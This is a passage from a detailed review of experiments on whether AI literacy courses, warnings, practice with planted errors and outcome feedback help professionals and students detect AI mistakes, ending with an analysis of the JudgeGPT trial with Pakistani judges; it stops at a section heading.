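In the most relevant trial on professionals, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) ran experiments with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus a short introduction to using it effectively. On a business problem chosen so that GPT-4 would tend to give a plausible wrong answer, about 84% of those without AI answered correctly, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 alone and about 60% of those who also had the introduction.

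The overview gave no protection and may even have done harm. But only about half the consultants worked on this problem, split across three groups, so a ten-point gap between two of the groups could be chance. On tasks that GPT-4 handled well, the overview group did slightly better than the group with GPT-4 alone. These results would make sense if the overview taught people to rely on the AI more without teaching them when to doubt it.

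An experiment by Pinski and others also found that teaching increased acceptance. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* reports that participants who read about AI handed decisions over to it 14.1 percentage points more often. The AI improved performance on average, so delegating more often was probably useful. But the experiment included too little bad advice to show whether people had learned to recognise it.

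In a school experiment, teaching had the opposite effect. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One group read a general introduction to ChatGPT. The other read the same introduction plus sections on how ChatGPT works, its limitations, how to write prompts and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The second group spent about four minutes reading. Everyone then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions. Four solutions were right, and four had errors that careful reading should reveal. The last two columns show discernment and the acceptance threshold, calculated from the published averages.

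| | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 81% | 56% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| Introduction and AI literacy sections | 63% | 49% | 0.37 | −0.15 |

Acceptance of both right and wrong advice fell, but only the fall for right advice was statistically significant. The text seems to have made students less willing to accept advice in general, without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. On these figures they were worse at it, though with so few students that could easily be chance. The trial was also too small to rule out a useful effect. Based on the published averages and spreads, the true change in over-reliance could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13. Puppart and Aru excluded five students who had skimmed the longer text in under 30 seconds, which probably removed some careless students from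 the taught group only and should have made the text look better than it was.

Two other details help explain the failure. The taught students felt significantly better informed than the others about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not about its limitations, the part meant to help them catch errors. Students who rejected a wrong solution also still had to find the right one, just as a doctor who rejects an AI's wrong diagnosis still has to make a diagnosis. Across both groups, students rejected wrong solutions 69 times but then found the right answer themselves in only 22 of those cases.

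Other short texts have done better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which over-reliance fell significantly after people read a short warning that an AI performs worse on data unlike the data it was trained on. People who can recognise an unfamiliar case can use such a warning to be sceptical there and still accept advice elsewhere.

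Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau gave people AI advice on classifying images and let its quality decline during the experiment. Even so, encouraging participants to distrust the AI did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it, the research centre TRR 318 reports in *Study published*.

In a small Japanese study, *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, asking doctors to judge the AI's output case by case didn't make their diagnoses more accurate. Ten physicians added this step and ten did not. The first group diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly and the second 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The first group judged correctly whether to trust the AI in 123 of 200 cases. They diagnosed 54.5% of those cases correctly, against 20.8% of the cases they misjudged. Judging the AI well may have led to better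 diagnoses, but it is at least as likely that doctors who recognised the disease could both diagnose it and tell whether the AI was right.

### A workshop with better results

The French workshop produced the clearest sign of improved discernment. Two days after it, Clerc and colleagues asked 76 pupils who had attended and 40 who hadn't to solve six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts contained the necessary details. The other half, without the pupils being told, left out something important, so the chatbot tended to give a vague or incomplete answer.

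| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used the suggested prompt when it was good | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Used the suggested prompt when it was poor | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |

General reluctance could explain the results in the first two rows. The workshop pupils became choosier mainly about poor prompts, which suggests better discernment, but the workshop's effect was not significantly larger for poor prompts than for good ones (p = 0.228). The pupils' ratings of whether the chatbot was correct are better evidence of discernment, because workshop pupils distinguished significantly more sharply between answers to good prompts and answers to poor ones (p = 0.012). Their final answers were also modestly better.

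The groups were existing school classes, chosen by timetable, so they may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were less motivated, their absence made the workshop look more effective than it was. The control group had no alternative lesson, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted beyond two days.

The kind of error probably matters as much as the length of the course. In France, the chatbot failed because the prompt lacked information, which pupils could discover by comparing the prompt with the exercise sheet. The workshop had taught that comparison, though on tasks from other subjects. In Estonia, ChatGPT made mistakes in its reasoning, and knowing that it predicts the next word doesn't help anyone find a faulty step in a proof. Clerc and colleagues say their workshop didn't cover checking facts against outside sources.

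The same distinction should apply in court, though none of these trials tested judges (researchers have studied a course for judges in Pakistan). A judge who learns that language models invent references can use tools she already has to look up every case that a draft ruling cites. If she learns that a risk score is sometimes wrong, she has no comparable check to make.

### Do people who know more about AI use it better?

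Several studies measured what people already knew about AI instead of teaching them. These studies are correlational, so differences in age, education, confidence or interest in technology could explain the results.

Some findings suggest that knowing about AI helps. Puppart and Aru describe a 2021 study by Jacobs and others in which clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the treatment the AI recommended as those who were "extremely familiar". The clinicians who knew more may simply have been less willing to accept AI advice in general. Ong and colleagues summarise a year-long survey of 372 senior medical students. Those who used AI more under supervision later reported higher AI literacy, and those with higher literacy tended to have higher critical thinking scores. The students rated themselves on all three measures.

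In an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn with 9,000 adults in nine countries, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. This may mean that a short course could teach beginners enough to make them trust AI but not enough to make them question it, which would fit the consultants' results. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people with different amounts of knowledge and didn't follow anyone as they learned.

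People who know more about AI may also be more overconfident when they use it. A study by Fernandes and colleagues found that ChatGPT users generally overestimated how well they had done, and that the more AI-literate among them overestimated by more, according to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*. This overconfidence could make them less likely to check the AI's answers, but it doesn't show that they accepted more wrong ones. If the literacy scores came from people's own ratings, the link may be partly circular, since people who rate their knowledge generously may rate their performance generously too.

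This is also a problem for courses, because a questionnaire is the easiest way to show that a course has worked. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had done a role-playing exercise about how language models learn rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 points, while a control group rated theirs at 51.4. The gains were largest on questions about data and programming. The two groups hardly differed on questions about recognising when an AI is trying to persuade them and about its influence on them. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' answers to questionnaires on AI and on their own thinking did not reliably predict how they handled the chatbot or how well they solved the problems.

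## Does practice with the AI's errors work better than instruction?

Practice lets people see what an AI's errors look like in a setting where mistakes do no harm, whereas a warning only tells them that the AI sometimes errs. In the few experiments that compared the two directly, practice made people check the advice more, but mainly for the kind of error they had already seen. The participants were mostly students and online volunteers.

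### Rare failures in a simulated spacecraft

The clearest comparisons come from Berlin, where engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life support system. When something broke, such as a valve, an automated aid raised an alarm and named the cause. The students could check the aid by clicking on gauges and graphs, but they also had two smaller tasks to do.

In an early experiment, some trainees received false diagnoses from a diagnostic aid during training, while others were only told that it might fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports that the first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But that group didn't look at the gauges more often when there was no alarm, although an aid can also be wrong by failing to raise one.

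Bahner and colleagues then tested that silent kind of failure on 24 students. All were told that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them afterwards how many faults they had detected. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

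| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that had no alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that had no alarm | 22% | 18% |

The students who had only heard the warning caught up after one failure. The benefit of the training was that this first failure could happen in a practice session, where it would do no harm. But practice with missed alarms did not protect against the wrong diagnosis at the end. About 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function that people rely on.

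*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a larger experiment with 88 students, all of whom were again warned beforehand. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session and gave all of them one at the end. Of the 44 students who had seen the early error, 2 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44. In the groups that worked with the aid longest, trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but students who had seen the early error kept checking. They looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for those who hadn't seen it.

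These students could check a diagnosis against the gauges and accept or reject it accordingly. More checking can therefore help people tell good advice from bad without making them suspicious of all advice.

Seeing an AI fail may also make people distrust it too broadly. *Training and AI Aversion*, a short seminar abstract, describes trained experts who gave an AI's advice less weight after seeing it underperform and more weight after it outperformed them. Their loss of trust extended to irrelevant tasks, whereas the lesson in Berlin was too narrow.

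### Does this contradict the view that training can't prevent automation bias?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that it affects experts as well as novices.

The experiments would contradict the review only if the review meant that training has no effect. Students who had encountered a wrong diagnosis followed the next one less often, but two of them still followed it, so training reduced the problem without eliminating it.

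The review also says that "simple practice" doesn't overcome complacency, which is insufficient monitoring of an automated system. This is plausible, because people who practice for hours with an aid that nearly always works may learn that checking it wastes time. Practice that includes failures gives them a reason to check.

The review attributes the bias mainly to attention, and the Berlin data show why this limits what training can do. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis in the larger experiment, 5 had opened every reading they needed to refute it. Four of those five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A caseworker who has learned to open the right file every time could likewise still fail to take in what it says.

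### What people learn from outcomes alone

People can learn an AI's weaknesses by seeing how its advice turns out if they have reliable cues and quick, clear feedback. Under those conditions, nobody would need to design practice cases.

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 online volunteers 50 rounds of a task. In each round, participants watched coloured dots for a second and saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most, with its stated confidence. They then judged whether the AI was correct and immediately found out. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful cue. The AI was right half the time.

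| The AI's stated confidence | Correct judgments in rounds 1–10 | Correct judgments in rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high when the AI was usually wrong) | 42% | 69% |

In the first group, people went from accepting 72% of right answers to 90%, and from accepting 48% of wrong answers to 18%. Their d′, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, rose from about 0.6 to 2.2 without any instruction about the AI's errors.

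Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model of how people translate the AI's stated confidence, c, into their own estimate, v, of the chance that it is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here b is the person's baseline trust and w is how strongly they respond to the stated confidence. After each round, both change in proportion to how surprising the result was. When the AI reports 50% confidence, the last term is zero and only b matters. People started with a b of about 0.6, so they thought such an answer had about a 65% chance of being right. After 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, their b was about −1.9, which corresponds to a 13% chance. This lower trust was useful because this AI was almost always wrong when it reported 50%.

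The reversed signal was much harder to learn. In the group that received it, 44% of participants still hadn't learned to use it by the last 20 rounds, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. The signal conflicted with what participants expected confidence to mean, and their responses to it barely changed when it misled them.

The task was unusually easy to learn from. Someone who used the confidence figures perfectly could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time, and everyone saw many of its errors in about nine minutes.

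Participants had less information to judge by in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Psychology students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions, each in a separate conversation, with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the third experiment, the model argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had given and felt about 95% sure of.

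The table covers the 203 students who had full conversations. (Another 217 saw only one-line hints.)

| The model's first four answers | Gave up their right answer, with feedback | Gave up their right answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

In an earlier experiment without feedback, the model's record made no detectable difference to whether students followed its advice. On the fifth question, which students felt unsure about, the always-wrong model convinced 89% of them and the always-right model 90%, although students rated the always-wrong model as making errors more often.

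Feedback taught students how reliable the model had been, which is also why 67% of one group gave up a right answer. Seeing the model be right four times gave them a sensible reason to trust it, but didn't help them notice that its fifth answer was wrong. In the first experiment, where the final advice was right about half the time, students accepted 76% of the right advice and 82% of the wrong advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Feedback had changed how readily students accepted a particular adviser's advice, but they showed no sign of being better able to tell whether that advice was right.

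Li and Steyvers's participants became more discerning because each answer came with a useful clue to whether it was right. Without such a clue, people can learn only how often the AI is right. If it is right most of the time, people who get outcome feedback will mostly learn to accept its advice, including the occasional mistake.

### When following the advice hides its errors

At work, people are rarely told that the AI was wrong. A doctor sees whether the patient recovers and has to work out from that whether the advice was right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians could do this.

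The physicians, recruited online, treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

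| | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians who followed the AI's labels produced evidence that seemed to confirm them. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients would recover in the first group and 14 in the second. Someone who only counted recoveries would conclude that the AI had classified the patients well, but the gap arose because the physician had chosen to treat fewer people in the second group. Physicians could test the labels by comparing only treated patients, who recovered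 at the same rate in both groups.

With the useless drug, about 21 patients would recover in each group. But the average physician would see about 16 recoveries after treatment in the "high sensitivity" group and only 8 in the other. To discover that the drug did nothing, physicians had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, and they left only six or seven "high sensitivity" patients untreated.

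Consistent with this explanation, physicians who gave the drug to more of the "low sensitivity" patients also rated it as more effective for those patients. However, they may have prescribed it more because they already thought it worked.

Vinas and colleagues also raise a fair objection to their own interpretation. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think the AI was untested, so deferring to it may have been sensible. This justifies their early treatment decisions better than their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. Also, no group saw the same labels from a human source, so it may not have mattered that the labels came from an AI.

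When the drug was effective, trusting the labels led the average physician to withhold it from about 13 "low sensitivity" patients. Six or seven more of those patients would have recovered if treated.

These physicians at least learned what happened to every patient, including those they left untreated, but judges get no such feedback on defendants they detain. In a training exercise, a physician can also ignore the labels for half the patients and see what happens, at no risk to anyone.

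### Choosing examples that show where the AI fails

People who learn on the job see whatever cases happen to arrive. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, propose choosing the cases for them. Their method has four steps:

1. Take past cases with known answers. For each one, work out whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right, and mark whom the person should rely on.
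2. Predict what the person would do without training. The method assumes that people apply the lesson of a similar case they have been through, and otherwise follow a habit such as "use the AI when unsure".
3. Find the case whose lesson, applied to similar cases, would prevent the most errors. Add it to the course and repeat until the course is long enough.
4. Have the trainee decide each chosen case. Then show her whether she and the AI were right and what the similar cases have in common, and ask her to write down a rule for when to trust the AI.

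Suppose an AI reads 100 scans and gets 80 right. It is right on only 3 of the 15 scans that show a pacemaker, but on 77 of the other 85. A doctor who always follows it also gets 80 right. If she is right on 70% of the pacemaker scans by herself, relying on her own judgment for all 15 would raise her total to between 87 and 88, so the method will probably choose one of those scans early. She would then reject more of the AI's wrong advice while still accepting its advice on the other 85 scans.

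Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on crowd workers who answered questions about written passages with an AI's help. About half of those who went through the teaching phase worked out where the AI went wrong, and their performance improved. It is hard to say how much of their advantage over the rest came from the lessons, because people who spot a pattern in the AI's errors may also be better at the questions.

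The method requires cases with known answers and errors that follow a pattern people can recognise. Its lessons also apply to only one version of one AI. If the vendor fixes the pacemaker problem, the doctor's rule will make her results worse until someone teaches her a new one.

### Correcting people's view of their own skill

A tutorial can also teach people to judge their own ability. In *Knowing About Knowing*, 249 people answered logic questions with advice from an AI. Some took a tutorial that gave them the correct answers and explained their mistakes. The tutorial was very effective at correcting their estimates of their own performance.

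The tutorial's effect depended on whether people had overrated or underrated themselves. Those who had overrated themselves tended to rely too little on the AI, and after the tutorial they relied on it more appropriately. People who had underrated themselves became significantly worse at using the AI and at the task itself. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju suggest that this second group may have started to feel superior to the AI after discovering they were better than they had thought. Overall, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

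The tutorial therefore seems to have changed how readily people accepted the AI's advice, which helped some and harmed others. An institution could test its staff first and give the tutorial only to those who overrate themselves, though this experiment didn't try that.

Gaole He's doctoral thesis describes a debugging exercise in which people critically examine an AI's performance to find its weaknesses. The exercise made participants rely on the AI less but did not make their reliance more appropriate, perhaps because they saw its weaknesses so early.

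### Teaching people to use what the AI doesn't know

Staff on a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have had an AI tool since 2016 to help them decide which reports of maltreatment need attention first. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports these workers had little or no opportunity to learn about the tool or how to work with it effectively.

Training for workers who screen calls about children can't easily score them on whether they accept right advice and reject wrong advice. The AI predicts a particular outcome, but the worker has to decide whether a child needs help now, and a child may need help even if the predicted outcome never happens. In *Training Towards Critical Use* (2023), Kawakami and colleagues therefore propose that training should instead teach "critical use", which means weighing the AI's prediction against information the AI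 lacks, such as the worker's knowledge of what a caller reported.

In a randomised online experiment, novices worked through quick practice cases with nothing at stake. They came to disagree with the AI in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. Their written explanations showed that they used the case narratives to decide when to rely on the AI's predictions.

This is encouraging if the experienced workers are right. The experiment measured how closely trainees resembled those workers, and a course could pass on the workers' mistakes along with their skill. For example, a trainee who learned to override like a typical bail judge in the mid-Atlantic city would do no better than chance.

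### The lung cancer experiments

*Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments on future professionals, which used an AI's output in the training itself. The researchers recruited 336 medical students in China who were new to reading scans. After a lecture, the students attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. For half of them, the instructor also showed the AI's output, including its estimate of the chance of cancer. All the students then diagnosed 30 chest scans, with or without the AI. The AI alone was right on 25 of the 30 (83%).

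| | No AI during diagnosis | AI during diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI in the workshop** | 68% correct | 75% correct |
| **AI in the workshop** | 71% correct | 81% correct |

Students who had the AI in both phases did best, though slightly worse than the AI alone. Their advantage over students who had it only during diagnosis came from accepting more right advice:

| Students with AI during diagnosis | Agreed with right advice | Agreed with wrong advice |
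|---|---|---|
| No AI in the workshop | 77% | 33% |
| AI in the workshop | 84% | 35% |

The workshop made students less hesitant about good advice but hardly changed how often they caught bad advice. These rates partly reflect what students could see in the scans themselves, since they did not first answer without the AI's advice.

Students who had the AI only during diagnosis raised far fewer false alarms than those who never had it, which made them more accurate overall. But their cancer detection rate was 9 percentage points lower, a harm that accuracy alone would have hidden. Students who had the AI in both phases had a detection rate about 5 points higher than those who never had it, though the evidence for that gain is weaker.

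In a second experiment, 240 students in three groups diagnosed the last 15 scans without the AI. Students who had never used it were right 78% of the time. Those who had seen a reduced version of its output in the workshop scored 82%, and those who had used it for the first 15 scans scored 88%. He and colleagues think the students learned to recognise cancer from the AI's mostly correct labels. If so, using the AI helped them learn the task, but the result doesn't show that they learned where the AI goes wrong. Experienced radiologists already know the task, so they might gain much less.

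Hospitals also rely on second opinions to catch errors, so He and colleagues simulated panels of three students who decided by majority. When students had the AI in both phases of the first experiment, the panels were right 89% of the time, compared with 81% for individuals. When students had it only in the workshop, the panels were right just 73% of the time, compared with 71% for individuals, because members tended to make mistakes on the same scans. If their mistakes had been independent, the panels would have been right about 80% of the time.

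### Drills with planted errors

These experiments suggest that institutions could train staff with regular planted-error drills. Staff would work through realistic cases in which the trainer had replaced some of the AI's advice with advice known to be wrong. After each decision, they would learn whether the advice was right and, if it was wrong, how they could have spotted the error.

Practice drills are attractive mainly because real errors are rare and often go undiscovered. If an AI is right in 95% of cases, a caseworker who handles 20 cases a week encounters about one error a week, and she may never find out which case it was in. A one-hour drill could show her ten errors and explain each one.

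The Berlin experiments tested the basic idea on students in a simulator. None of the experiments described above tested repeated drills on professionals in their own work. In the trial on doctors in Pakistan, researchers planted errors to measure their effect, not to train anyone.

Drills could also lead people to reject good advice. Someone who sees the AI fail in half of the practice cases may conclude that it fails as often at work. Trainers would need to tell people the AI's real error rate and score them on how much correct advice they accept as well as how many errors they catch. They would also need to include several kinds of error, since the Berlin students who had practised on missed alarms were no better at catching a wrong diagnosis.

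A fair test would have one group practice spotting the AI's errors while another group spent the same amount of time reading an explanation of those errors. A month later, both groups would judge new cases in which the AI's advice was correct, contained a familiar error, or contained a kind of error neither group had seen. If the practice group caught more of the familiar errors and accepted correct advice just as often, practice would have taught them something that instruction hadn't. Their results on the unfamiliar errors would show whether the skill extended to other kinds of error.

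A trainer of judges would first have to decide what counts as an error. She could plant a wrong date of birth in a defendant's file, but she couldn't plant a wrong prediction in the same way. If a tool gives a defendant a 20% risk of missing court and he misses it, the score may still have been right, because one in five defendants with that score is expected to miss court.

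## What happened when judges were trained or warned?

The largest trial of AI training for judges took place in Pakistan, where researchers gave more than a thousand trial judges a legal chatbot and a course on how to use it. Judges who took the course used the chatbot far more, and for somewhat different tasks, but the trial did not test whether they caught its mistakes. In an American experiment on people with jury experience, not judges, a court-ordered warning about risk scores did not improve participants' judgment.

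### The JudgeGPT trial

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe JudgeGPT, a chatbot they built for Pakistan's trial courts using OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, the system searches 128,292 Pakistani judgments and 943 statutes by keyword and passes the ten best-matching passages to the language model. The model then writes an answer with footnotes, each of which the judge can open to read the source.

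The 1,559 participants had all volunteered, and they made up about half of the country's trial judges. Only about a quarter said beforehand that they were familiar with language models. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups:

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool and targeted course | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| Tool and general course | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
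| General course only | 182 | No | Technology and law |

The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom over three weeks, with take-home assignments and a final project. Judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT. They also repeatedly practised checking its answers against the sources, because language models sometimes invent citations. The lecturer recommended editing and summarising as useful, low-risk tasks and warned against asking broad legal questions that aren't tied to a particular law or precedent.

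The general course had the same number of lectures. It covered legal research, machine learning and the limits and biases of AI, but did not teach judges how to use JudgeGPT.

In principle, this is the design that the trials on Pakistani doctors lacked. Comparing the two groups that had the tool but took different courses should show what the targeted course added. The effect of access alone should show up in a comparison of the two groups that took the general course, since only one of them had the tool.

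### What the course changed

The targeted course had a large effect on how much judges used the tool. The table compares each group that had JudgeGPT with the group that had only the general course.

| | Tool and targeted course | Tool and general course |
|---|---|---|
| Logins per judge | +56 | +10 |
| Prompts per judge | +212 | +25 |
| Say they use generative AI at least weekly | +13 points | +6 points (could be chance) |
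| Support for using AI at work, on a scale of 1 to 4 | +0.23 | +0.23 |

Mehmood and colleagues estimate that use increased about fourfold. The gap in the table is wider, probably in part because most judges on the targeted course received JudgeGPT months before anyone on the general course. After 40 weeks with the tool, judges on the targeted course had sent an average of more than 200 prompts each, compared with fewer than 50 for judges on the general course.

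Some of that use was homework, since the targeted course set five assignments that required the AI. But the gap kept widening long after the three weeks of lectures ended. Use eventually fell, from 692 people logging in to JudgeGPT in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, out of about 1,500 with accounts.

The last row of the table shows that judges came to support AI equally whichever course they took, so access to the tool seems to have been enough to increase their support. Even among the judges without JudgeGPT, about 55% said they used some form of generative AI at least once or twice a week.

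The way judges were assigned to the three groups complicates the comparison between courses. *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), the trial's registered design of October 2024, describes two separate lotteries. In February 2024, the researchers divided the first 979 volunteers into two waves, both of which would eventually get the tool and the targeted course. Another 580 judges signed up later, and a second lottery divided them among all three groups. The two smaller groups therefore consisted entirely of later volunteers, who made up only 218 of the 1,197 judges on the targeted course.

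The early volunteers rated their legal research skills higher than the later ones did (about 6.7 out of 10, compared with 6.2) and used online legal resources more. When Mehmood and colleagues compared only the 218 with the judges drawn in the same lottery, the targeted course and tool raised self-reported frequent use by 8 points, which could be due to chance, compared with 21 points in the first wave. They do not break down the login records in this way. The difference in use is probably too large for the early volunteers' enthusiasm to explain all of it, but the "four times" figure does not come from a purely randomised comparison.

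### What judges asked for

A language model sorted the judges' prompts by task. For the average judge, 40% of conversations involved open legal questions, such as whether a plaintiff has to appear in person when filing a family suit. Improving text the judge had already written accounted for 17%, drafting new text for 15%, finding sources for 12% and summarising for 4%.

Compared with the general course, the targeted course raised the share of editing and summarising and lowered the share of open legal questions, as the lecturer had recommended. This is probably good advice, because a judge can check grammar edits against her own draft but may have to redo the research to check an answer about the law.

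The targeted course changed the mix of tasks, but it also greatly increased their number. Suppose a judge on the general course held 18 conversations, all on open legal questions. If a judge on the targeted course held 75 conversations and 40% were on such questions, that would still be 30 conversations. (The totals of 18 and 75 roughly match the average number of prompts after 40 weeks.) Judges on the targeted course therefore probably got more answers of the risky kind than judges on the general course, even though those answers made up a smaller share of their use.

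Some judges also asked JudgeGPT how to decide a case, and such requests made up about 8% of the average judge's conversations. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over a business that had supposedly belonged to their father, and asked what the fate of the case should be. More broadly, in about a fifth of prompts, judges handed over a substantial part of their work, such as choosing the outcome, supplying the reasoning or writing an order from little more than the facts. A judge's ability to recognise a bad answer matters most for these requests.

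### Did the courts resolve more cases?

In the result that received the most attention, Mehmood and colleagues estimate that a district with the median share of trained judges, about 20%, resolved 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with no trained judges. That is 6.3% of the average district's total.

This estimate comes from comparing districts rather than randomly chosen judges, because Pakistan publishes case totals by district. The researchers calculated what share of each district's judges had received the tool and targeted course in March 2024, then tested whether districts with higher shares resolved more cases in 2024, relative to earlier years, than districts with lower shares.

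A lottery chose which volunteers got into the March wave, so the share of a district's judges who were trained depended partly on how many had volunteered. In a court of 20 judges, the lottery would pick about five (25% of the court) if 10 volunteered, but only about one (5%) if two did. The share of trained judges therefore partly reflects how keen a court was on new technology, and a keen court may have been speeding up for other reasons.

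The districts looked similar beforehand in caseload and other characteristics, which supports comparing them. But a lot else was changing. For example, the number of cases closed nationally rose by 50% between 2023 and 2024. A comparison of districts with equal shares of volunteers would be more convincing, because only the lottery would make their shares of trained judges differ. The published analysis adjusts for the number of judges and vacant posts, but not for the number of volunteers.

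The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. The researchers calculate that it implies each trained judge resolved about 38 more cases a month, on top of a usual 115. But usage records show about ten conversations per account each month from March to August 2024, when only the first wave and a few test users had accounts, and some of those conversations were homework. Each conversation would have had to lead to almost four more resolved cases. Judges may also have reused good templates, passed on tips to colleagues or used other AI tools, but this is still a lot to expect from ten conversations a month.

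The paper's summary table also lists a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges, but a share can't be higher than 1. If some entries are numbers of judges instead of shares, they would tend to be highest in big districts, where a national rise in closed cases adds the most. An alternative analysis that used the number of trained judges and adjusted for court size also found an increase, but with more uncertainty.

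Even if the whole increase is real, it can't be credited to the training. The court data end in December 2024, and neither group on the general course started until February 2025, so the estimate covers the tool and the targeted course together. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that the gains may depend on targeted training. This is plausible given how little the other judges used JudgeGPT, but it can't be tested with the court data.

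### Appeals and writing quality

The researchers also checked whether faster work led to worse decisions. One measure was the rate of appeals, which averaged 19 per 1,000 resolved cases. It was slightly lower in districts with more trained judges, by less than 1% at the median share of trained judges, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the strictest corrections for testing several outcomes at once.

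The appeal rate is a weak measure of whether decisions were correct. Litigants may accept a wrong ruling because they can't afford a lawyer, or appeal against a correct one because they are determined to win. If an AI invents a precedent and neither side looks it up, there may be no appeal. Some appeals against decisions from late 2024 would also have arrived after the data ended. The rate at which higher courts overturned the rulings would be more informative, but Mehmood and colleagues expect it to take several years to measure.

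The other measure was the quality of the judges' written opinions. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini compared opinions by the same judge from before and after the intervention, and chose the better one on clarity, presentation of facts, legal reasoning and overall legal quality. It chose the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and the targeted course, compared with 42% for judges without the tool.

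To check the measure, two Pakistani lawyers each rated the same 90 pairs of opinions without knowing which opinion came first. They agreed with the model on 70.6% of the pairs that neither side had rated a tie, and with each other on 73.0%. Guessing would produce about 50% agreement. The model therefore seems to predict a lawyer's rating about as well as another lawyer would, so it is a useful but rough measure.

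The finding is less reliable than the measure. It covers only 259 judges, and a joint test of the two groups with the tool was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). The estimated improvement was larger among judges given the tool and only the general course than among those given the tool and targeted training, but it was too uncertain to mean much. The published results don't support the warning in the paper's appendix that access without targeted training may lower the quality of opinions.

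The sample also differs from the original plan. An earlier registration, Ash and Mehmood's *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), said that the judicial academy would supply random samples of judgments from before and after the training. Instead, the researchers collected opinions that judges submitted through the course, and judges may have picked ones they were proud of. The registration also listed the quality of judgments as a primary outcome and the number of resolved cases as a secondary one.

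Above all, a well-written opinion can be wrong. The lawyers and the model compared texts, and couldn't tell from them alone whether a witness said what the opinion reports.

### The missing test of whether judges caught errors

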